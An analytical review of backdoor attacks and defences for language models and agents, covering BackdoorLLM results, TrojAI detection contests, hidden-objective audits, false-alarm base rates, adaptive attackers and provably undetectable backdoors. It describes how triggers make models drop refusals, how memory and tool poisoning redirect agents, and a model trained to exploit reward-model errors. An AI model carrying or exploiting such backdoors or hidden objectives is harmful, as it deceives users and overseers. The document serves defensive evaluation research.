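Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and complies with 90 when the trigger is present and 60 when it is absent. The ASR is 90%, but the backdoor accounts for only 30 percentage points of that, because the model complies with 60 requests even without the trigger. If the trigger never turns compliance into refusal, it makes the model comply with 30 of the 40 requests it would otherwise refuse, or 75%.

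Mistral-7B is very close to this example, with an ASR of 88.9% with the trigger and 57.6% without it, a difference of 31 points. Llama-2-13B has almost the same ASR with the trigger, but its ASR falls by 80 points without it. A reader who saw only the ASR with the trigger would think the two backdoors were equally powerful.

Even 31 points overstates the attack's effect on Mistral. The model already complied with 84% of the harmful requests before the attack, so someone who wanted harmful text from it hardly needed a backdoor. With the trigger, the backdoored model complied only about 4 points more often. Most of the 31-point gap came from it complying *less* often without the trigger, probably because the fine-tuning data included harmful requests paired with refusals, to teach the model to misbehave only when triggered. Llama-2-7B's compliance without the trigger rose instead, from 21%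 before the attack to 34% afterwards, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened its refusals in general.

The baseline matters in classification too. On film reviews, the average ASR was between 96% and 99% with the trigger and between 49% and 59% without it. There are only two labels, so even a perfect classifier would give the attacker's chosen label to about half the reviews.

*Under the Skin* (2026), which tests models that accept both text and images, reports an extreme case. In one of these models, four refusal backdoors had an ASR of 100% both with and without the trigger. The model had learned to refuse everything, which any user would notice.

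### Edited weights, hidden states and reasoning examples

BadEdit worked well on small, old models and poorly on newer ones. In one test on film reviews, the trigger raised the ASR from 58.9% to 99.5% in GPT-2, but only from 48.1% to 60.7% in Llama-3-8B. In another test, the ASR of Llama-2-7B was lower with the trigger than without it. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this attack better. But size may not be the reason, because the larger models were also newer and had more training in following instructions, and BadEdit's inventors developed it on GPT-2.

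The hidden-state attack was erratic. It raised toxic output in Llama-2-7B from 17.3% to 82.9% on open-ended prompts. It failed to raise the jailbreak ASR for Llama-2-13B on open-ended prompts (28.3% before and 25.4% after), but raised it from 25.2% to 98.5% when the model had to choose between two answers. The bias results for the Llama models mean little because most of these models scored above 90% before the attack. It is also doubtful whether this is a backdoor in the usual sense, because the "trigger" is a change to the model's internal activity, not something in the input. An attacker who can make that change while the model is running could presumably alter its answers directly.

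BadChain needs the least access. The attacker corrupts some of the worked examples in a prompt so that the model copies a false step, such as multiplying the right answer by 2.1, into its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B included the false step 82.5% of the time but gave the exact answer the attacker wanted only 8.6% of the time. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%.

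Li and colleagues infer that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable. The scoring partly explains this pattern, because a model has to solve the problem correctly before it can multiply the answer by 2.1. Without the attack, Llama-2-7B solved 21.2% of the problems and Llama-3-70B solved 88.5%. The larger model also copied the false step more often, which gives the inference some support, but the difference between the models was much smaller than in the exact-answer scores.

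The GSM8K attack may not have been very selective either. The team corrupted all eight worked examples, and Llama-3-70B's "benign accuracy" fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. If benign accuracy is measured on questions without the trigger, as the name implies, the model answered almost all of them wrong.

These results don't support a simple rule about how model size affects vulnerability. Reese and colleagues cite BackdoorLLM as an indication that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The BadChain results match that, but Li and colleagues found the opposite for BadEdit.

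### Seven defences

Li and colleagues tested seven defences against the data-poisoning attacks, using only Llama-2-7B and only the refusal and jailbreak backdoors. One defence uses GPT-4 to detect prompts that contain a trigger, and it performed poorly. The other six change the model or how it generates text. The table shows their average ASR with the trigger present.

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreak |
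|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing less important weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the temperature (randomness of word choice) | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CROW (retraining for consistency between layers) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during generation) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

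The 84.2% here comes from the paper's main jailbreak results. Its defence table gives 96.1% for jailbreaks with no defence, but that column repeats the film-review results. Every defence seems to lower the ASR by at least 10 points from a baseline of 96.1%, but all except CleanGen changed it by less than 2 points from 84.2%.

Li and colleagues think refusal backdoors are easier to remove because they always produce the same sentence, whereas each jailbreak needs a different answer. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training and so help the attacker. They call for defences designed for jailbreak backdoors, and the project's slides, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), list the lack of an effective defence of this kind as a problem for future work.

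That seems too harsh on CleanGen. The backdoored Llama-2-7B complied with 34.0% of harmful requests even without the trigger. If CleanGen left that rate unchanged, it cut the trigger's effect from 50 percentage points to about 8, and the remaining 34 points come from a general weakness that a backdoor defence isn't meant to fix. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report compliance without the trigger after each defence.

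The temperature result deserves less trust. The best setting against refusals was 3.0, but a language model usually writes gibberish at that temperature, which may be the only reason the refusals stopped. The paper's measure of text quality, perplexity, didn't change at all, which suggests that the team didn't measure it on text generated at that setting.

### Newer models and agents

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and most of the models in BackdoorLLM have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. An appendix reports jailbreak ASRs of 81% to 86% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, but gives no ASR without the trigger for comparison. Companies now use much larger models, often as agents that plan, store information and operate software, so these figures may not apply to deployed systems.

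Later benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) compares attacks that train a small set of additional weights with attacks that need no fine-tuning, but offers little on defences. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, describes a few hundred backdoored versions of six newer open models, from Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Llama-3.3 with 70 billion. It reports the ASR with the trigger, without it, and on datasets not used in training. It also compares the models' general abilities with those of control models that had the same kind of fine-tuning but no poison.

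Most models still didn't show the planted behaviour without the trigger, and the trigger also worked on the unfamiliar datasets. But the attacks had side effects. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by −7.5 to +10 points compared with the controls. When the team tried 12,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of the trigger, many of them also switched off refusals, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. Testing models only without the trigger would miss this, because it doesn't show whether other words work too. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models with such obvious damage.

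*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on more recent commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car, and the attacks enter through their planning, memory or tools. Attacks through memory had the highest average ASR for most model families, at 78% for GPT models, 75% for Gemini and 55% for Claude. Results for individual tasks varied far more. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one memory attack succeeded in 86.5% of coding tasks and none of the web tasks.

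A coding agent can pass its tests and still delete a database, so ordinary task scores don't reveal these attacks. In one coding test, Claude completed 85.4% of the tasks under attack and 75.8% without an attack. The method behind CleanGen, which looks for unusual word probabilities, gave only a weak and inconsistent signal of an attack in agents.

However, Feng and colleagues don't report how often the agents show the attacker's chosen behaviour without a trigger. This matters most for the driving agent, where the attacker wants unsafe actions such as a sudden stop. GPT-4o-mini completed only 39.5% of the driving tasks without an attack, and some of its ordinary failures may look the same as successful attacks.

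The commercial models in this benchmark also had no backdoors in their weights. The attackers corrupted the material around the models, which is a realistic threat to agents but differs from poisoned training. The results therefore don't measure how easily someone could plant a backdoor in Claude or GPT-5-mini during training, and outside researchers can't test that without access to the developers' training process.

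## Blind detection contests and the research they steered

The second claim is that comparison steers research towards defences that work. Toolkits like BackdoorBench offer little evidence on this, because nobody has to respond to their results. The TrojAI programme offers more, because IARPA paid teams to build backdoor detectors, NIST scored them on hidden models, and the organisers tried to make each round harder than the last. Its final report therefore shows what the organisers rewarded and how the teams responded.

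Payment complicates the evidence that TrojAI steered research. IARPA's *TrojAI*, a page about the programme, lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the four main contractors. Other researchers could also enter, but Reese and colleagues involved fewer of them than they had hoped. Much of TrojAI's documented influence was therefore on teams under contract to the programme.

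### How a round worked

For each round, NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models for a task such as reading road signs. They published some of each kind as a training set for teams to study. They withheld others as a test set, on which each team could run its software about twice a day. In most rounds they also withheld a holdout set, to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

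NIST ran each team's software on a virtual machine with no network connection. An official entry also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models, so that other people could use it after the contest.

The programme built 19,264 models in this way, and about half of them had backdoors.

| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text models for a single task | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
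| Cybersecurity models | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models are only 1% of the total but take up a quarter of the storage, which helps to explain why there are so few. The training sets also shrank, from 1,000 models in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024, partly because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with few examples.

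The triggers became more varied. Early ones were coloured shapes stuck on a sign, while later ones worked only on one category of sign, in one position or in one colour. Some were filters that tinted the whole picture, which defeated detectors built to find a small patch. In object detection, where a model draws boxes around the things it recognises, a trigger could make a box move or disappear.

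NIST also chose which models to include. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) is a collection of models that it trained for TrojAI but left out. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of them, more than the contest used. Some were spares, and others fell short of the required accuracy or ASR. The official test sets therefore consist mostly of backdoors that work very well, so a detector's score on them is little guide to how well it detects weaker ones.

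### What teams did to improve their scores

The main score was originally cross-entropy. A detector outputs a probability that each model has a backdoor. If it assigns probability p to the correct answer, its penalty for that model is −ln p. Its score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector judges ten models with 99.9% confidence each time and gets nine right. The penalties for the nine correct answers are close to zero, but the penalty for the wrong one is 6.91, which brings the average to 0.692. Answering "50%" for every model gives 0.693, almost the same score, without distinguishing between the models at all. If the detector caps its confidence at 90%, its score improves to 0.325, although it still makes the same mistake.

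The teams soon worked this out. They capped their probabilities and spent a lot of time calibrating them, adjusting them so that, say, about 80% of the models rated at 80% really have backdoors. Calibration is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't find any more backdoors. The incentive to calibrate was strong, though. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector ranked models fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing.

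The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. It depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so capping the probabilities doesn't help. But someone checking a single model has nothing to rank it against and still needs a threshold for calling a score suspicious, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

A limit on running time had a better effect. In the August 2022 object-detection round, a detector had 10 minutes per model, but existing methods needed about 50 hours because they had to search over every box and every pair of categories. A team led by Purdue University built ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 in that round and 0.93 in the next object-detection round. This is probably the clearest case of the contest steering researchers towards something useful, since few buyers would spend two days checking one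 model.

Each early round also had a target score that a team had to reach to beat the round. After reaching it, teams tended to try more experimental methods, which often scored worse. This was sensible, because a bad submission didn't affect a team's best result.

### Scoring repairs with fidelity

From 2022, TrojAI also covered mitigation, which it scored mainly by fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

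Suppose a repair cuts the ASR from 0.95 to 0.19 and the clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. It has removed 0.76/0.95 = 0.8 of the attack and kept 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Multiplying the two parts makes it hard for a repair to score well by ruining the model. The hypothetical repair that left the network useless but scored 0.615 on BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate has a fidelity of only 0.04.

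For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This weakens the protection, because each question has four options and a model that guesses still gets about 25%. By late December 2024, the leaderboard for repairing language models had seven entries. One had cut the average ASR to 40.5%, the lowest of any entry, but its models scored 25.1% on MMLU, compared with about 59% for the least damaged ones. The repair had in effect made the models useless, yet the entry still had a fidelity of 0.30.

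Clean models cause another problem. They have no attack to remove, so TrojAI sets the first part of the formula to 1 for them. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors and 9 were clean. If the published fidelity is an average over all 21, which fits the other figures, an entry that did nothing would score 9/21, or 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored lower. The best scored 0.52 and left an ASR of 66%, and the sample code that NIST gave to teams came third.

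Repairs to image classifiers went much better. An SRI method that corrects the network's internal activity reached a fidelity of at least 0.94. But SRI had trained it on 288 other road-sign classifiers from an earlier TrojAI round, half of them backdoored, and the method also needed 300 reference images. A company with one suspect model is unlikely to have similar resources.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

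Detection research in TrojAI converged on two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. The detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and feeds them to a small classifier trained on labelled clean and backdoored models. This is usually fast, and in one malware round the whole test took about ten minutes.

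Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model on ordinary inputs and searching for a small change that makes it give some other answer. In a clean model, this usually takes a large or complicated change. If one small patch turns almost every stop sign into a speed-limit sign, the model is probably backdoored. The search takes much more computation, and it can miss a trigger that is large or varies from one input to the next.

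Neither approach won everywhere. The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each one in four of the rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Trigger inversion performed more consistently than weight analysis. The Purdue team's detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in every image, text and object-detection round for which the report lists them, from June 2020 to February 2023. Weight analysis was excellent in some rounds and poor in others. One weight-analysis method that had scored 0.96 fell to 0.52, close to guessing, in the February 2023 round, which used more varied data and network designs than the previous object-detection round.

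The way NIST made the models also affected the results. When it fine-tuned many models from one public original, a detector could subtract the original's weights and examine only what had changed. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, so NIST trained models from scratch where it could. That was a reasonable way to make the contest harder, but it isn't obviously more realistic. If an attacker downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again, a defender who can identify the original can make the same comparison.

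Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew. A backdoor that needs large changes to a small network can be spread over many tiny changes in a large one, and the detector has to learn more features from the same number of examples. This seriously limits the use of weight analysis on current language models.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

If a contest steers researchers towards defences that work, the winning detectors should also work outside the round they won. NIST's evaluators tested this on three image-classification rounds by running the detectors from each round on the models from the other two.

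Most detectors did worse on models from other rounds than on those from their own. The Purdue team's detectors from August 2020 did well on that round's models, less well on those from December 2020 and poorly on those from February 2021. A team from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue team's February 2021 detectors showed some progress, as they also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December. But SRI's detectors from February 2021 failed on the models from both earlier rounds. This was a fairly mild test, because all three rounds required the same kind of detector for the same kind of task.

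The best counterexample comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. SRI's detector examines how small changes in an agent's observations affect its choices. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on agents that cross a simulated lava field and, with no further tuning, 0.98 on agents from a randomised version of the field.

These failures are different from overfitting to the hidden test. For the February 2021 round, the evaluators compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout sets. Several did much better on the training set, which means they had partly memorised the published examples. None did clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. So withholding the test models seems to have kept teams from learning the answers through repeated submissions, at least in the one round the evaluators checked. But the teams had still specialised in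 the kind of model that NIST was making at the time.

A later analysis found that many detectors still worked on new network designs and data sources but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. A buyer often doesn't know these details. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

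### Natural trojans and false alarms

As an example of a natural trojan, which no attacker planted, Reese and colleagues imagine a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the model learns that a pitch means a school. A country that knew this could hide a base by building a pitch on it.

Such cases are difficult for trigger inversion, which finds changes that flip the model's answer but doesn't show how the model came to respond to them. The Purdue team found that natural triggers caused many false alarms in the August 2020 round. Its remedy, Ex-Ray, compares the effect of a suspected trigger inside the network with the ordinary difference between the two categories. If the suspected trigger mostly adds the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. The team reports that Ex-Ray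 raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

It is less clear how much natural trojans affected the contest. The report's summary of lessons says they often led to false alarms, but one of its experiments doesn't support this. The evaluators took the image classifiers from September 2022 and searched for patches that would fool them. Some searches on backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger. When the evaluators excluded those cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and small patches on the sign, like the triggers used in that round, had an ASR of at most 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The evaluators concluded that natural trojans did not seem to be distorting the scores.

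Both findings may be right. NIST had trained the September 2022 models to resist adversarial examples, and the Purdue team says natural triggers are common in models without such training, like those of August 2020. But a third analysis found evidence against this explanation. In several rounds, the clean models that many detectors wrongly flagged had received more of this training than other clean models. False alarms were a problem in TrojAI, but the evidence doesn't show how many came from natural trojans.

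### Perfect scores on twelve language models

The April 2024 round tested detectors on language models, with 12 training models and 12 test models. To qualify, a backdoored model needed an ASR above 0.95 for each of its triggers and an MMLU score above 0.38. Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0, ranking every backdoored model above every clean one.

The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, succeeded by looking for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks how the model continues. The continuation usually depends on the question, but after the first word of a planted sentence, the model tends to produce the rest of that sentence whatever the question was. Outside the contest, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, most of which the team had made itself.

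This works because the backdoors produced a fixed sentence. NIST's designers noticed the same weakness in the triggers. After training on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given "mercury" would complete the phrase by itself. In a later round they planted a less predictable behaviour: the model answers the question correctly, then advertises an invented product in new wording each time. A detector that looks for a memorised sentence has much less to find in such a model.

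The evaluators then ran each team's best detector on models with weaker backdoors. They chose 12 models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round but left out of it, all of which still did well on MMLU but had an ASR below 0.95 for every trigger. The results for the four perfect detectors varied a lot, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

With so few models, the exact figures mean little. If 6 of 12 models have backdoors, there are 36 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so ranking one pair wrongly changes the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. The evaluators also picked detectors with perfect scores, which could only stay the same or fall. Still, a drop from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to dismiss as bad luck. A buyer who had seen only the leaderboard would have had no reason to prefer any of the four detectors.

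The same experiment had a very different result in the August 2023 round, which used smaller models that answer questions by selecting a passage of text. This round measured attack success by F1 score, the overlap between the model's answer and the attacker's. Official models had to score at least 0.75. The weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, so their backdoors failed more often than they worked. Yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, and good detectors didn't lose noticeably more than bad ones.

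So a backdoor with a low ASR can still be detected. Training can leave traces in a model even when the backdoor rarely works, and a detector can pick up those traces whether or not the attack succeeds. It may also have helped that the teams had 120 training models in the question-answering round, compared with 12 in the language-model round. The evaluators didn't separate these explanations, and doing so would need far more than 12 language models.

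Another experiment on the April 2024 models suggests that how a backdoor is planted matters too. The evaluators trained simple probes, which read a model's internal activity and predict whether the backdoor is active. When NIST had trained the models to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, the probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the response could appear anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. Within each group, the ASR was a much weaker predictor of how well the probes worked.

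### Other contests and blind audits

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 was a similar public contest for image classifiers. It had four tasks, each with one network design and 250 training models, half of them backdoored. All the models were trained from random weights, whereas TrojAI by then often fine-tuned existing models. This difference changed which method worked.

One TrojAI weight-analysis method, retrained on the 2022 challenge's models, had a ROC-AUC of only 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs. The neurons in a network can be reordered without changing what it does, so networks with different random starts are hard to compare weight by weight. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But on TrojAI's September 2022 models, sorting cut the score for one network design from 1.00 to 0.80, because the weights of models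 from a common original are already lined up and sorting loses that information. Results from either contest alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to whether sorting helps in general.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models and set a harder task. Competitors received a list of planted harmful responses and had to find the exact trigger for each. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly what a simple baseline achieved. Competitors could often find other text that produced the planted response. Natural trojans cause the same difficulty for detectors of image backdoors.

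Another contest, held in 2024, tested whether people could understand the triggers that software reconstructs. It used one image classifier with 16 backdoors, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. TrojAI's evaluators entered a method that came second. Its reconstructions of some stickers were easy to recognise, with 92% of people identifying a clownfish and 82% a smiley face. Only 5% to 27% identified the triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Most of the other entries also did poorly on these.

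A blind audit is more like an investigation than a leaderboard. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the systems that score its answers, even by exploiting those systems' known errors. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

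*AuditBench* (2026) turns this into a benchmark, with 56 language models that between them have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't help the agent, so a tool's own score was a poor guide to the result of a whole investigation. TrojAI's leaderboard couldn't have shown this, because it tested automatic detectors and deliberately excluded investigators.

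However, the audits aren't a direct replacement for TrojAI. Their hidden behaviours generally appear in ordinary conversation, so an investigator might come across them, whereas a backdoor may show no effect until someone uses a rare trigger. Every audited model also had a hidden behaviour, so the exercises test whether an auditor can identify a problem but not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model, which TrojAI did measure.

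### What the contests produced and left out

The contests changed what researchers worked on. TrojAI's teams made trigger inversion much faster, extended it from images to text and object detection, and learned to work with a few example models instead of a thousand. They also studied attacks. Researchers at Indiana University showed why reconstructing a trigger is often easy, then designed an attack called GRASP that makes it hard. Much of this would probably have happened more slowly without the shared models and funding, but there is no similar field without a contest to compare it with.

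It is harder to say whether the research moved towards defences that work. The scores rewarded detecting the kinds of backdoor that NIST could make in bulk, and the teams adapted to that very efficiently. ODSCAN solved a problem that real users would have, while capping probabilities helped only on the leaderboard. BAIT falls between the two, because a real attacker might well plant a fixed sentence but could easily choose something else.

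TrojAI left some gaps deliberately. It concentrated on finished models, so it didn't test ways of finding poisoned examples in training data. It also left out backdoors built into a network's design, because a buyer can compare the design with a published one. Other gaps came from cost and timing. The largest models had about 9 billion parameters, and the programme didn't test audio models, advanced reasoning models or agents that use software. Its work on repairs began late and ended with methods that can't guarantee a clean model. Reese and colleagues list most of these gaps as subjects for future research. Companies now sell reasoning models and agents far larger than anything in the contest, but a TrojAI team that had worked on them would have gained nothing on the leaderboard.

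## What a defence's benchmark score leaves untested

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share is presumably far smaller among the models a company checks from a public repository, and that difference alone can mean that most of a good detector's alarms are false. Attackers may also know which detector the company uses, or plant backdoors unlike any in the test.

### Base rates and false alarms

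Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test of 10,000 models, half of them backdoored, it correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250. So 95% of its 5,000 alarms are right.

Now suppose that only one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and that the detector checks a million models. It catches 95 of the 100 backdoored ones. But it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 49,995 models. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are right.

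In general, if p is the share of models with backdoors, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, then:

Share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Models with backdoors | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, and one in 10,000 is only an illustration. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal the problem because it measures how well a defence separates backdoored models from clean ones, regardless of how rare the backdoored ones are.

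Security teams have met this problem with other detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model built to detect malicious commands among the ordinary ones run on computers. When the team checked for false alarms, they found far more than expected, and later realised that the low base rate of malicious commands was the cause. They could have raised the detector's alarm threshold, but it might then have missed more attacks.

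For half the alarms to be right when one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, a detector can wrongly flag only about one clean model in 10,500. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the test would need about 31,500 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. TrojAI's official sets contained fewer than 10,000 clean models, spread over many tasks.

Many tests of backdoor detectors use only a handful of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The detector flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but the published false-alarm rate came from clean models all trained with the same recipe. In a later run, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms without missing any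 of the 50 backdoored models in that run. This is an improvement, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

False alarms can be a worse problem for defences that check every query, because a popular model answers far more queries than anyone downloads models. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a defence in which a smaller "draft" model tries to predict what the main model will write. Poor predictions suggest that a trigger may have changed the main model's behaviour. Most of the false alarms came from ordinary queries with short answers, which a busy service would receive all the time.

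In the example above, an alarm still raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.01% to 0.19%, so a company could first use a detector that needs little compute, then run a second one on the models it flags. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 3.5% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. With a third such detector, 41% of the models flagged by all three would have backdoors.

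The assumption that detectors err independently is doubtful, though. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* measured how often different teams' detectors were right about each clean model. In most rounds, they were right half the time or less on 4% to 14% of the clean models. A second detector would therefore often repeat the first one's false alarms. A different sort of check, such as asking the supplier for the training data, would probably add more than another detector.

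### Attackers who know the defence

A benchmark tests a defence against a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker who knows the defence can choose the attack it handles worst, or invent a new one, so the defence's average score over the list may be a poor guide to how well it would stop that attacker.

The draft-model defence shows how much a benchmark score can depend on which attacks are tested. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked like ordinary ones. *SpecGuard* attributes this to the near-perfect attack success rate of the test attacks, because when a trigger fails to activate the backdoor, there is no unusual behaviour to detect. Misses would matter more with a backdoor that works only some of the time. The method can also fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models then agree on the malicious answer.

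Researchers studying adversarial examples ran into this problem first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that even where a model outperforms people on ordinary inputs, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing. An ordinary test set measures average performance, so it can miss the worst cases that an adversary looks for. Defences that did well in their inventors' tests repeatedly failed when other researchers designed new attacks against them.

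That field at least had a precise problem to work on. A common rule let the attacker change each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range. Real attackers don't have to obey this rule and can, for example, use a sticker that changes a few pixels a great deal. But the rule made results comparable and let researchers search automatically for the worst permitted change. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this simplified problem as still largely unsolved after a decade.

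They argue that progress is even harder to measure with language models. They compare six research areas on seven difficulties, and poisoning and backdoors are the only area with all seven:

- defining a successful attack
- limiting what the attacker may do
- saying what counts as a piece of training data
- searching for the strongest attack
- building defences on clear principles
- measuring harm and usefulness
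- reproducing results

Some of these difficulties are specific to backdoors. A language model goes through several stages of training, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. Researchers also lack a good way to search for the most effective poisoned examples. To measure what the poison did, they would ideally train the same model again without it, but training a large model once can cost millions of dollars.

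If nobody can search systematically for the strongest attack, a defence that "withstood an adaptive attack" withstood only the one its testers thought of. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 55% of those from AI conferences and 67% of those from security conferences consider an adaptive attacker. They warn that considering one doesn't by itself show that a defence works.

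The attacks in a test may also be too similar. An attack can be hidden in one place and obvious in another. The WaNet attack, for example, is hard to see in the picture but leaves clear signs in the network's internal activity, while Adap-blend does the reverse. Testing a defence on five attacks that all hide in the picture is therefore much like repeating one test. Only nine of the 183 papers report how well the attacks were hidden.

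Rando and colleagues discuss objections to their argument, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial puzzles to real security, and that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that there may be progress in the average case but see hardly any in the worst case. The worst case seems more important for backdoors, because the attacker can prepare for months and needs only one backdoor to work.

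### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better testing can't close this gap completely if some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a loan-approval model. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to tell any customer how to get an application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

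"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. What the team can prove depends on what the defender can see.

The contractor can plant such a backdoor in any model if the defender can only query the model. The contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. The model works normally unless the input contains a valid signature. The defender would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. The team also shows that these backdoors can survive further training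 by the customer.

If the defender can inspect the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple models. One uses random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen waves before fitting a classifier. The other is a network with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the contractor uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points).

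Given these theorems, a perfect score can't mean that a detector would catch every possible backdoor. But they don't show that TrojAI's detectors must fail. The signature result doesn't apply to defenders who can inspect a model's weights, as those detectors could, and the backdoors that can't be found by inspection were for much simpler models than TrojAI's.

Later work has both weakened and extended these results. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the backdoor for random Fourier features gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples. They then construct a backdoor for deep networks that does give an advantage, provided that the network meets three conditions:

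- Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- Its other layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The owner of this backdoor has a secret pattern z. Unlike the yellow square on the stop sign, z leaves the model's output almost unchanged when added to any input x, even though x and x + z may be very different. Nobody else can efficiently find a pair of inputs with outputs that close. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different things as the same.

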